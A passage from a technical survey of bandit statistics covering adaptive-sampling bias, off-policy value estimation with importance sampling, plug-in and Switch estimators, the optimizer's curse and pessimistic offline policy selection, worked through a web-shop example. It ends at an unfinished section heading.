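Shin and colleagues call that message misleading for practitioners, who often stop when results look good and then report the best arm. Stopping early after high rewards makes the covariance negative, which biases the sample mean upward. For example, if a shop shows a page until its first sale and the true rate is 50%, the observed rate averages log 2, or about 69%. Choosing the arm with the highest sample mean also pushes the reported value up. The net bias can have either sign, but Shin and colleagues prove that it is positive for the arm selected by lil'UCB, a method for finding the best arm. So an arm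 that looked good in an adaptive experiment may well earn less once deployed.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most the sample mean's standard deviation times the ratio of the count's standard deviation to its average. The bias is therefore small compared with the random error if the counts are nearly the same in every run. But low regret makes the counts unpredictable on some instances. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026) prove in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* that if a learner's worst-case regret is at most a sixteenth of the maximum possible, then that regret times the largest standard deviation of any arm's count is at least a constant times T^(3/2). At the optimal regret of order √(KT), some count must have a standard deviation of order T/√K, which with two arms is a fixed fraction of all the rounds.

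Unpredictable counts can also make confidence intervals unreliable. The usual intervals assume that a sample mean is approximately normal, but Dimakopoulou, Ren and Zhou warn in *Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference* that this assumption can fail for data from UCB or Thompson sampling.

### What it costs to remove the bias

One remedy is to set aside half of each arm's rewards and never use them to choose which arm to pull. The sample mean of the reserved rewards is unbiased, provided every arm has some. In the opening example, the estimate would use only 50 of the worse arm's 100 rewards, so its standard error would rise from 0.1 to about 0.14. The learner would also choose arms using half the data, so it would need about twice as many pulls, and incur about twice the regret, to reject the worse arm with the same confidence. Zhang and Wang's initial period of equal sampling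 also avoids the bias, but the estimate then ignores all later rewards.

Inverse-probability weighting uses all the data. It divides each reward from an arm by the probability with which the learner pulled that arm in that round, counts the other rounds as 0, and averages over all T rounds. This gives more weight to rewards the learner was unlikely to collect, which removes the bias caused by the sampling rule. But a few heavily weighted rewards can dominate the estimate, and its variance grows with the sum of 1/πₜ, where πₜ is the probability of pulling the arm in round t. Simchi-Levi and Wang use this estimator, and in their simulations the estimates varied more as α increased.

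Under the sampling schedule in the earlier table, the weighting makes estimates less accurate. For a worse arm with mean 0 and σ = 1, the weighted estimate's standard error is 0.037 at α = 0.5, compared with 0.032 for a fixed-count sample mean with the same number of pulls. The two errors are 0.19 and 0.13 at α = 0.75, and 1.0 and 0.37 at α = 1. The method doesn't work with standard UCB, because in most rounds UCB pulls the worse arm with probability zero.

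Nie and colleagues propose a third approach, which estimates the means from the likelihood of the rewards given the choices the algorithm made. It reduced both the bias and the overall error in their experiments, but it requires knowing how the algorithm chose its arms. The lower bound of σ/(8√E[n₂]) still applies to it, since that bound covers both biased and unbiased estimators.

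## How well can one policy be valued from another policy's data?

Besides removing bias from adaptive data, inverse-probability weighting can estimate what a policy would earn without anyone running it, which matters when running it is dangerous or forbidden. *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2015) gives the examples of a helicopter that an untried policy might crash and a treatment that doctors can't test on patients for legal or ethical reasons. Often there are records from some other policy, called the behaviour policy. Off-policy evaluation uses the rewards in those records to estimate the value of the policy of interest, called the target policy.

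Write b(a) for the probability that the behaviour policy pulls arm a, and π(a) for the target policy's probability. The dataset holds N independent records, each with an arm drawn from b and a reward from that arm. The counts nₐ are random, but they don't depend on the rewards as they do under adaptive play. The target policy's value is

v = Σₐ π(a) μₐ

Suppose the shop has started showing page 3 to a few visitors, and wants to know what would happen if most visitors saw it.

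| Page | Behaviour b | Target π | Ratio π/b | True rate | Times shown | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 800 | 392 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.55 | 160 | 88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.60 | 40 | 25 |

The true value of the target policy is 0.575. The plug-in estimator puts the sample means into the formula for v, with 0 for any arm that has no data:

Σₐ π(a) x̄ₐ = 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.589

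The importance-sampling estimator multiplies each reward Xᵢ by the ratio ρ(a) = π(a)/b(a) for the arm Aᵢ that produced it, and averages over all the records:

(1/N) Σᵢ ρ(Aᵢ) Xᵢ = (0.125 × 392 + 2 × 88 + 12 × 25)/1000 = 0.525

A purchase on page 3 counts twelve times because the target policy shows that page twelve times as often. This estimator is right on average, but its estimate here is too low, mainly because the shop happened to show page 3 to 40 visitors instead of the expected 50. Li and colleagues point out that the plug-in estimator is the same formula with the observed frequency nₐ/N in place of b(a). This corrects for chance differences between how often a page was shown and how often it was expected to be shown.

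### The bound for large samples

Li and colleagues prove that as N grows, the smallest worst-case squared error approaches V/N, where

V = Σₐ π(a)² σₐ² / b(a)

Arm a supplies about N b(a) rewards, so its sample mean has variance σₐ²/(N b(a)), which is the one-arm bound. The value formula multiplies that arm's error by π(a), which multiplies the variance by π(a)². For the shop, V is 1.88, and page 3 accounts for 92% of it. With 1,000 records, the typical error is at least about 0.043. Running the target policy on 130 visitors would give the same accuracy.

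The proof of such a bound uses the two-mean argument, but we must also choose how to spread the difference between the two instances over the arms. For Gaussian rewards, raising arm a's mean by δₐ adds π(a)δₐ to the value and N b(a)δₐ²/(2σₐ²) to the divergence. If the two values must differ by 2h, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the divergence is smallest when δₐ is proportional to π(a)σₐ²/b(a), where it equals 2Nh²/V. With a single arm it was 2nh²/σ², so the earlier bounds carry over with V/N in place of σ²/n. For the shop, the hard alternative raises page 3's rate by 6.6 percentage points, page 2's by 1.1 and page 1's by 0.07, which raises the target policy's value by 4.3 points. Any test between the two instances is wrong at least a quarter of the time in one of them.

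At finite N, Li and colleagues prove a bound of 0.02V/N, provided that N or the range of possible means is large enough. Some condition is necessary. Suppose the target policy always pulls an arm with b(a) = 0.001 and σ² = 0.25, whose mean lies between 0 and 1. With 100 records, V/N is 2.5, but an estimator that always returns 0.5 never has a squared error above 0.25. Li and colleagues' condition holds in this case from N = 150. The preprint, *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014), states a bound of V/(4N) with no condition. This example contradicts that bound, which would be 0.625 here.

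The plug-in estimator attains V/N as N grows, but importance sampling doesn't. Its mean squared error is exactly (V + W)/N, where W = Σₐ π(a)²μₐ²/b(a) − v² is the variance due to which arms the behaviour policy happened to pull. For the shop, W is 2.45, so the typical error is 0.066, compared with 0.044 for the plug-in estimator. If the rewards had no noise, V would be zero but W generally would not, so importance sampling can be worse than the best estimator by any factor. A common variant divides by the sum of the ratios instead of by N, which gives an estimate of 0.583 on the shop's data. This usually reduces the error, but Li and colleagues show that the variant doesn't attain V/N in general either.

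The plug-in estimator can have a large error when there are many arms and few records, because it counts the value of any arm missing from the data as zero. Suppose 1,001 arms always give a reward of exactly 1, both policies choose among them uniformly, and N = 500. About 61% of the arms are missing from the data, so the plug-in estimator returns about 0.39, while importance sampling returns exactly 1, the correct value. Li and colleagues show that in this set-up the plug-in estimator's squared error is at least 184 times the minimax risk, and that this factor grows in proportion to K.

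Li and colleagues also tested the estimators on logs from a commercial search engine, where each version of the results page for a query was an arm and a click was a reward of 1. The target policy chose evenly among the ten most frequent pages. For the query "facebook", with 2,178 arms, the plug-in estimator's error was fairly large at intermediate sample sizes, then fell quickly to the optimal level. The variant of importance sampling did very well from the start. For "gmail", with 648 arms, that variant's error never fell to the optimal level. A hybrid that fills in the missing arms using importance sampling gave encouraging early results, but they left its theoretical analysis open.

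### Arms that never appear in the data

With N = 1,000 and b(a) = 0.001, arm a supplies one reward on average, but it is missing altogether with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. When it is missing, the data are the same whatever its mean is. If that mean could be anything from 0 to R, the target policy's value could be anything in an interval of length π(a)R, and any estimate is at least half that length away from one end. Therefore

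worst-case squared error ≥ ¼ R² π(a)² (1 − b(a))ᴺ

For a target policy that always pulls this arm, with R = 1, the bound is 0.092, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.30. Doubling the assumed range R quadruples the bound. If the means have no known limit, no estimator can guarantee a finite error, because there is always some chance that the data include no pulls of this arm.

The probability of missing the arm falls fast, to about 0.00005 with 10,000 records. But many rare arms together can be a problem even if each matters little. Suppose there are 10,000 arms and 100 records. The 100 arms that the behaviour policy uses least have a combined probability of at most 1%, so the records miss all of them with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, again about 0.37. A target policy that uses only those arms is therefore as hard to value as the single missing arm. Li and colleagues use this argument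 to show that with up to √K records there is always some target policy for which every estimator's worst-case error is a constant fraction of R.

If b(a) is zero, as when the shop had never shown page 3, an analyst can only report an interval for the new policy's value. The analyst may still be able to compare two policies. If both would show a never-tested page to 10% of visitors, the page contributes the same unknown amount to each policy's value, so it cancels in the difference. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) applies this idea to policies that choose among tools. In bandit terms, before allowing for sampling error, the interval for the difference between the values of π and π′ has length R Σ|π(a) − π′(a)|, where the sum is over the arms that never appear in the data.

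Intervals are useful even when every arm appears in the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as a natural check before deploying a new policy, and notes that valuing a policy is easier than finding the best one. On the shop's data, a 95% interval around the plug-in estimate is about 0.50 to 0.68. Under the behaviour policy, 50.5% of visitors bought, so the shop can't yet be confident that the new policy is better.

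### The best estimator at every sample size

The two lower bounds cover different cases, and neither has a matching estimator at every sample size. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits*, found the minimax risk at every N for rewards between 0 and R, assuming that the analyst knows b. Up to constant factors, it is

R² × min over sets S of [ π(S)² + (1/N) Σ_{a∉S} π(a)²/b(a) ]

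where π(S) is the target policy's total probability on the arms in S. The formula splits the arms into those whose data are worth using and those whose data are too thin. Using an arm's data adds variance, and ignoring the arms in S leaves an error of up to Rπ(S).

The Switch estimator attains this rate. It uses importance sampling for arms outside S and sample means for arms in S:

Σ_{a∈S} π(a) x̄ₐ + (1/N) Σ_{i: Aᵢ∉S} ρ(Aᵢ) Xᵢ

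Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, introduced switching between methods at a threshold on the ratio ρ(a). Ma and colleagues show where to put the threshold, and the reason comes from their lower-bound proof. The proof compares two instances. In the first, every mean is R/2. In the second, the mean of each arm a is higher by Rδ(a), where δ(a) is at most ½. The proof makes the difference in value between the instances as large as possible while keeping the divergence between them at or below ½. The best choice is to make δ(a) proportional to ρ(a) until it reaches ½, and to hold it there for arms with larger ratios. Those arms form S, and their means could rise to the top of the range without the change being reliably detectable from the data.

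If a single rare arm dominates the calculation, it belongs in S when the analyst expects to observe fewer than 0.5 rewards from it. That little data is nearly useless, and Ma and colleagues note that replacing the sample means in S with zero doesn't change the rate. For the shop's three pages, S is empty once N reaches 10, and the Switch estimator then reduces to plain importance sampling.

That is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that importance sampling is suboptimal even with unlimited data, because the two results use different classes of instances. Li and colleagues fix each arm's noise level, which may be tiny. Ma and colleagues allow any rewards between 0 and R, so the worst case includes noise with variance R²/4. Importance sampling's squared error is never more than R² Σ π(a)²/(b(a)N), so for large N it is within a factor of about four of the best guarantee. The shop would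 still do better with the plug-in estimator, but a result that holds only up to constant factors can't show this.

Ma and colleagues tested the three estimators on simulated arms that paid 0 or 1 with equal probability. The target policy was uniform over K arms. The behaviour policy gave √K of them a probability of only 1/K² each and divided the rest evenly, and N was 1.5K. They averaged over 100,000 trials and fitted a power of N to each squared error:

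| Estimator | Predicted power of N | Fitted power |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | −1 | −0.97 |
| Importance sampling | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Plug-in | 0 | −0.10 |

With K = 100 and N = 150, the ten rare arms have ratios of 100. The expression in the minimax formula is 0.072 with their data and 0.015 without it. The plug-in estimator fails because even an ordinary arm has no samples about 22% of the time, which keeps the estimate about 0.11 too low however large K becomes.

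### When the behaviour policy is unknown

Old logs often record the chosen arm but not the probability of choosing it. The plug-in estimator can still be computed from such logs, but importance sampling and Switch can't, because they need those probabilities. The worst-case error over all behaviour policies is also no longer informative, because some policies almost never pull the arms that matter, and then no estimator beats always answering zero by more than a constant factor. Ma and colleagues therefore divide an estimator's squared error by the minimax risk for an analyst who knows the behaviour policy, and take the worst case of this ratio.

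The plug-in estimator's ratio is at most a constant times s, the number of arms the target policy may use. Once N is at least of order K/log K, there are target policies for which no estimator can get the ratio below a constant times s/log K. So not knowing b can multiply the squared error by nearly s, and the typical error by nearly √s.

A pollster who interviews 1,000 people can draw some conclusions about millions of others because the pollster knows how likely each person was to be in the sample. Importance sampling similarly relies on knowing how likely the behaviour policy b was to choose each arm. If the analyst doesn't know b, the missing arms may be missing by chance or because b avoided them, and the analyst can then infer little about them from the other arms' rewards.

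In a simulation with K = 100 and N = 200, Ma and colleagues made 99 of the arms so rare that each supplied about 0.2 rewards on average. They varied s from 20 to 100 and used the Switch estimator's error as a stand-in for the minimax risk. The ratio of the plug-in estimator's error to the Switch estimator's error rose by about 0.075 for each extra arm, or by 6 over the whole range. With enough data, this disadvantage disappears because the plug-in estimator attains V/N without using b.

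An analyst may know only that the behaviour policy chose every arm with probability at least ν. If ν is at least log K/N, even the rarest arm supplies at least log K rewards on average, and the plug-in estimator is optimal up to a constant. If ν is below about 1/(N log K), no estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks towards zero. Many datasets fall between these limits. With 500 arms and 1,000 records, the limits are 0.0062 and 0.00016, and even a uniform behaviour policy falls between them, with ν = 0.002.

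For this middle range, Ma and colleagues built an estimator from Chebyshev polynomials, which stay as small as possible over a chosen interval. The plug-in estimator is biased because it counts an arm as zero when the arm is missing from the data, which has probability about e^(−N b(a)). The new estimator rescales the sample mean of each arm with only a few rewards, by an amount that depends on the number of rewards. This multiplies the bias by a polynomial in b(a) that is small wherever b(a) might plausibly lie. The method requires a known ν and a target policy that spreads its probability over many arms, and the proof treats the number of records as a Poisson random variable. Ma and colleagues left open how to remove the need to know ν.

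In simulations where each rare arm supplied one reward on average, the squared error of the Chebyshev estimator fell roughly as N^(−0.51), while that of the plug-in estimator fell only as N^(−0.02). Ma and colleagues also estimated the average rating of 500 films from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, using random samples in which popular films appeared far more often. Switch, which had access to b, was the most accurate at every sample size. The Chebyshev estimator was more accurate than the plug-in estimator, especially on small samples.

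### Very large sets of arms

Some problems have so many arms that most will be missing from the data. For a shop that knows something about each visitor, Li and colleagues treat every combination of visitor type and page as a separate arm. When visitors vary enough, few combinations occur twice, so there are few sample means to plug in. Wang and colleagues prove that importance sampling is then optimal up to constant factors, which it is not in the plain bandit with fixed noise levels.

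Sequences of choices are even harder to value, because each sequence counts as a separate arm. If a reward depends on making 20 correct choices in a row between two options, a behaviour policy that chooses at random will make them in about one episode in a million. After a million episodes, there is a 39% chance that the sequence has never occurred.

*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) shows that the problem can remain even when standard measures of coverage look good. In its example, the target policy has value ¼ under one model and ¾ under another, but only a fraction p of episodes carry any information about which model is right. Telling the models apart with 95% reliability takes at least about 4.8/p episodes, and p shrinks exponentially as episodes get longer. The paper gives the optimal estimator, so neither a better algorithm nor more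 computing power would reduce the number of episodes needed.

The problem can be much easier when the arms' rewards are related. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) study settings where the target policy's value is a linear function of known features. Their error bounds depend on the number of features and on how well the data cover the features that the target policy encounters, rather than on the number of arms. In a bandit with linear rewards, an analyst can value an arm that nobody has pulled if its features are a linear combination of the features of arms in the data.

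## Where does a learned policy's suboptimality come from?

A shop that uses old records to estimate the value of policies will usually want to choose one too. The obvious method is the greedy rule, which estimates every arm's mean reward and picks the arm with the highest estimate. In the first example, this rule picked page 1, the worse page, for a suboptimality of 0.05. It did so because page 1's sample mean was too high by 0.04 and page 2's was too low by 0.06.

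### Splitting the loss

Let a* be the best arm and â the arm the learner chooses, and write μ(a) and μ̂(a) for the true and estimated means of arm a. Adding and subtracting the two estimates gives

μ(a*) − μ(â) = [μ̂(â) − μ(â)] + [μ(a*) − μ̂(a*)] + [μ̂(a*) − μ̂(â)]

The estimates on the right cancel, so the equation holds for any estimates and any way of choosing. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a more general version for problems with several steps, where errors add up along the paths that the learned policy and the best policy take. The table gives the paper's names for the three parts, with values for the shop's greedy choice.

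| Part of the loss | Jin and colleagues' name | This dataset | Average over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of the chosen arm | Spurious correlation | 0.04 | 0.022 |
| Underestimate of the best arm | Intrinsic uncertainty | 0.06 | 0 |
| Best arm's estimate minus the chosen arm's | Optimisation error | −0.05 | −0.010 |
| Suboptimality | | 0.05 | 0.012 |

The greedy rule chooses the arm with the highest estimate, so its optimisation error is never positive, and is zero when it picks the best arm. The rule's suboptimality is therefore at most the sum of the other two parts.

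The underestimate of the best arm averages to zero because which arm is best doesn't depend on the data, and that arm's sample mean is right on average. This requires that the number of samples from each arm not depend on the rewards. Nie and colleagues showed that sample means tend to be too low in logs from an adaptive learner, so there the best arm's underestimate would usually average above zero.

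The learner chooses an arm using the same rewards that determine the error in that arm's sample mean. A page that happened to get eager visitors has a higher sample mean, which makes it more likely to be chosen. So although each page's sample mean is unbiased, the chosen page's sample mean is too high by 0.022 on average.

Suppose the shop showed each page to 100 new visitors and re-estimated the rates, without changing its choice. The chosen page's rate would no longer be overestimated on average, but the average loss would still be 0.012 because the page would be the same. All of that loss would now count as optimisation error, since the chosen page might not have the higher estimate in the new data. The new data would correct the value the shop reports for its choice, but would improve the choice only if the shop used them to choose again.

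### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) gave that name to the bias in the chosen option's estimate. They were writing about decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

In Smith and Winkler's example, an analyst compares three options using estimates with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. If all three options are truly worth 0, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The table shows what happens as the true values move apart. The disappointment figures come from their 2007 correction, because a simulation error had made the original figures far too low (0.22 instead of 0.54 at a spacing of 1). The last column follows from the same set-up.

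| Spacing between true values | Chance of picking the top option | Expected disappointment | Expected suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Disappointment is the amount by which the chosen option's expected reward was overestimated. It is largest when the options are equally good, so the choice doesn't matter. A large disappointment therefore doesn't prove that the analyst chose badly.

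Disappointment still matters to anyone who relies on the reported value. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) reviewed 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* that reported gains from a data-driven policy. All but two had estimated the gain with a fitted model, a method that the curse affects. Bastani and colleagues then simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. The standard method still gave employment gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range of published estimates for the real problem. After seeing the critique, one team that had published such an estimate established gains for its policy by a method that doesn't depend on a model.

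In a plain bandit, choosing an arm with one half of the data and evaluating it with the other removes the overestimate of the chosen arm's reward. Bastani and colleagues show that this can fail when a policy tailors its choice to each individual, because the policy then relies on a fitted model, and models fitted to the two halves can have the same biases.

### One large overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound on the greedy rule's loss that treats overestimates and underestimates very differently. For a bandit it reads

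μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ minₐ { [μ(a*) − μ(a)] + [μ(a) − μ̂(a)] } + maxₐ [μ̂(a) − μ(a)]

To prove the bound, we can write the loss, for any arm a, as [μ(a*) − μ̂(a)] + [μ̂(a) − μ̂(â)] + [μ̂(â) − μ(â)]. The middle bracket is never positive, because â has the highest estimate. The last bracket is at most the largest overestimate of any arm. The bound holds for every a, so we can choose the arm that makes it smallest.

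The minimum is small if at least one good arm has an estimate that isn't much too low. The maximum is small only if no arm at all has an estimate that is much too high. Consider three arms with means 0.90, 0.88 and 0.10:

- If the best arm's estimate is only 0.50 and the others are exact, the learner picks the 0.88 arm and loses 0.02.
- If the worst arm's estimate is 0.95 and the others are exact, the learner picks the worst arm and loses 0.80.
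- If all three estimates are too low by 0.30, the learner picks the best arm and loses nothing.

The bound equals the actual loss in all three cases. In general, it exceeds the loss only when another arm's overestimate is larger than the chosen arm's.

Buckman and colleagues illustrate the danger with 1,000 arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1. One arm has mean 0.99 and 10,000 pulls in the dataset. The other 999 have mean 0.01 and one pull each. The greedy rule almost never picks the best arm, although most people would pick it at a glance.

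Each bad arm is pulled once, and with probability 0.01 that pull gives a reward of 1, which makes the arm's sample mean exactly 1. This happens to about ten of the 999 bad arms on average, and the probability that it happens to none of them is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004. The good arm has a sample mean of 1 only if all of its 10,000 pulls give a reward of 1, which has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The greedy rule therefore picks a bad arm more than 99.99% of the time and loses 0.98 in expected reward, about as much as picking an arm at random.

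In the decomposition, the overestimate of the chosen arm is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and the optimisation error is about −0.01. The underestimate of the best arm is typically within 0.001 of zero, so another million pulls of that arm would change almost nothing. A few more pulls of the bad arms would help a lot, because the chance that at least one of them has a perfect record falls to about 10% with two pulls of each and about 0.1% with three.

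More records don't make the greedy rule reliable if the number of rarely pulled arms can grow too. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that for every number of records N of at least 500, there is a bandit in which the greedy rule has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.29, even though the best arm supplies over 90% of the records on average. The bandit has to change with N, because in any one bandit the arms that the behaviour policy sometimes pulls will eventually supply enough rewards for accurate estimates.

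Buckman and colleagues argue that realistic problems can resemble a bandit with a thousand arms and one pull each. In a problem with many situations, each complete policy acts as an arm, so there are far more arms than records. They add that most policies in realistic tasks are bad and that the data contain little information about most of them. If so, some of the many bad policies will look better than the few good ones by luck, and the greedy rule will perform close to its worst case. This argument is plausible but unproven, and it doesn't apply when the behaviour policy tries everything often enough, because then no policy's estimate will be far too high.

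Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which starts from a prior belief about the options and pulls each estimate towards it. If all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, this corrects the reported values but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some options have fewer samples than others, it can change the choice, because the estimates with the least data move the most. In the example of 1,000 arms, with a uniform prior on each mean, an arm that succeeded on its only pull gets an estimate of 0.67, while the good arm stays at about 0.99, so the learner picks the good arm.

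### Choosing the highest lower bound

The pessimistic rule needs no prior. It attaches a confidence width w(a) to each arm, chosen so that with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within its width of the true mean. The learner then picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, L(a) = μ̂(a) − w(a). Whenever the widths hold,

μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ μ(a*) − L(â) ≤ μ(a*) − L(a*) ≤ 2w(a*)

The mean of the chosen arm â is at least its lower bound L(â), which is at least L(a*) because no arm has a higher lower bound than â. The estimate μ̂(a*) is within w(a*) of the best arm's true mean, and L(a*) is w(a*) below that estimate, so L(a*) is at most 2w(a*) below the true mean. The suboptimality is therefore at most twice the confidence width of the best arm, even though the learner doesn't know which arm is best.

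For rewards between 0 and 1 and counts fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid width:

w(a) = √( log(2K/δ) / (2nₐ) )

In Buckman and colleagues' example, with 1,000 arms and δ = 0.01, the width is 0.025 for the good arm and 2.47 for each of the others. The good arm's lower bound is about 0.965, while a bad arm with one success has a lower bound of −1.47. The pessimistic rule therefore picks the good arm, and its suboptimality is guaranteed to be at most 0.05. For the greedy rule, the same widths guarantee only that the suboptimality is at most w(a*) plus the largest width of any arm. This bound is about 2.5, which is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

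If we use the lower bounds as the estimates in the decomposition, the chosen arm's overestimate is never positive while the widths hold, and neither is the optimisation error. The best arm's underestimate now averages w(a*) instead of zero, because the rule lowers each arm's estimate by its width. Pessimism therefore removes the harm from poorly sampled bad arms, but it can cause a loss that depends on how well the data cover the best arm.

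Rashidinejad and colleagues express the guarantee in terms of the behaviour policy. If that policy pulls the best arm with probability b(a*), and N is at least 8 log(1/δ)/b(a*), the suboptimality is at most

2√( log(2K/δ) / (N b(a*)) )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Halving b(a*) doubles the number of records needed for the same guarantee. The number of arms matters much less: at δ = 0.01, going from 10 arms to 1,000 requires only about 1.6 times as many records, provided b(a*) stays the same.

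Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for problems with several steps, where the bound is twice the sum of the widths along the best policy's path. They call this an oracle property because the learner does about as well as if it had known in advance which data mattered. This is weaker than having an actual oracle, which in a bandit would identify the best arm and lose nothing. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later version of the method, with widths that account for variance, needs close to the smallest possible number of samples when the situations and actions can be listed in a table.

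When the best arm has few rewards, the guarantee is weak and the rule can choose badly. The shop's 1,000 records from the previous example show this, with δ = 0.05:

| Page | Times shown | True rate | Sample rate | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.055 | 0.435 |
| 2 | 160 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.122 | 0.428 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.245 | 0.380 |

The greedy rule picks page 3, the best page, while the pessimistic rule picks page 1, the worst, and loses 0.10. This loss is consistent with the guarantee because it is less than twice the width for page 3, which is 0.49.

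Comparing with a different arm gives a better guarantee. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that the proof works with any arm a in place of the best one, so the loss is at most μ(a*) − μ(a) + 2w(a) for every a. With page 1 as a, this bound is 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21. The pessimistic rule can therefore do nearly as well as any arm that the data cover well, but it may not use an excellent arm with little data. No algorithm can entirely avoid loss from poor coverage of the best arm.

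A learner can also subtract only a fraction α of each width. Buckman and colleagues' bound on the loss is then

minₐ { [μ(a*) − μ(a)] + (1 + α)w(a) } + (1 − α) maxₐ w(a)

With the shop's data, the learner picks page 3 for α below 0.61, page 2 for α between 0.61 and 0.89, and page 1 above that. The bound is always smallest at α = 1, since no arm's width exceeds the largest one. Buckman and colleagues nevertheless expect the best α to lie between 0 and 1 in general. A worst-case bound can't be used to determine whether full pessimism is best for a given shop.

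### Early experiments

Buckman and colleagues tested these predictions in 2020 on an 8-by-8 grid where the learner can move in four directions and a fifth of its moves go in a random direction. Even this small grid has 4⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁸, policies that assign one move to each square. They compared the greedy method with imitation, which copies the behaviour policy, and with two kinds of pessimism. "Uncertainty-aware" pessimism subtracts confidence widths, as above, while "proximal" pessimism penalises any departure from the behaviour policy, however much data there is.

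One experiment kept the dataset at 2,000 moves and varied the behaviour policy from random to optimal. The other varied the dataset from one move to 200,000. Averaged over 1,000 trials, the results followed the pattern the theory predicts. The greedy method needed varied data, and imitation was only as good as the policy it copied. The uncertainty-aware method did well whenever the data covered what a good policy would do. The proximal method improved somewhat on imitation but did not approach the optimum as the dataset grew, because its penalty never shrinks.

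They also trained neural networks on 500,000 moves from each of four games in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. On these games they tested only proximal pessimism, because they knew of no sound way to compute confidence widths for a neural network. It did well on data from a near-optimal player, where the greedy method did poorly, and it did somewhat better than imitation when the data were more varied. The evidence is thin, because they ran only three trials per setting and tuned on a single game. In Freeway, the pessimistic method barely improved on imitation, even though the greedy method was close to optimal when the data came from a moderately random player.

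## Which part of the suboptimality can no algorithm remove?

On the shop's 1,000 records, the pessimistic rule lost 0.10 while the greedy rule lost nothing, so that loss was avoidable. We need lower bounds on suboptimality to find out how much loss no rule can avoid. Lower bounds on estimation error aren't enough, because a learner can often pick the right arm without estimating its mean accurately.

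### Choosing well with poor estimates

Take two Gaussian arms with σ = 1 whose means differ by D, and a learner that has n rewards from each and picks the higher sample mean. The difference between the sample means has mean D and variance 2/n. It has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−D√(n/2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Each mistake costs D, so

expected suboptimality = D × Φ(−D√(n/2))

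With n = 100:

| Gap D | Chance of picking the worse arm | Expected suboptimality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.018 |
| 0.106 | 23% | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.0001 |
| 1 | about 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻¹² |

Each sample mean is off by 0.08 on average in every row, but the suboptimality ranges from 0.024 to almost zero, because choosing the worse arm loses little reward when the gap is small and rarely happens when it is large. With ten rewards per arm, each sample mean is off by 0.25 on average, yet the better of two arms with a gap of 1 can still be identified about 99% of the time.

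Picking the arm with the higher sample mean loses the most, about 0.24/√n, when the gap is about 1.06/√n. No other rule has a smaller worst-case loss. Suppose two instances are equally likely and have the same average of the two means, but arm 1 is better by D in one and arm 2 is better by D in the other. The arm with the higher sample mean is then more likely to be the better one, so picking it gives the lowest average loss over the two instances. Any other rule must lose at least as much in one of them. Taking D = 1.06/√n gives a minimax loss of about 0.24/√n, which is multiplied by σ for other noise levels.

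The shop's first example was almost this worst case. With σ = 0.5 and 100 visitors per page, the hardest gap is 0.053, and the true gap was 0.05. The greedy rule's expected loss of 0.012 was therefore within about 1% of the smallest loss that any rule could guarantee.

Economists know this problem as minimax-regret treatment choice. Charles Manski proposed judging rules for choosing medical or social treatments by their largest expected loss, and Jörg Stoye found exact solutions for small trials. For two treatments with yes-or-no outcomes and equal group sizes, the solution is to choose the treatment with more successes and toss a coin if they tie. Under this criterion, it can be better to act on evidence well short of statistical significance, because a wrong choice between nearly equal treatments does little harm.

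A proof of a decision bound also needs different instances from a proof of an estimation bound. For estimation, it's enough that one arm's mean could be either 0.4 or 0.5. If another arm is known to have mean 0.9, that uncertainty causes no loss in the decision. It can cause loss only if the other arm's mean is between 0.4 and 0.5, because the best arm then depends on which value is right.

### When some arms have few rewards

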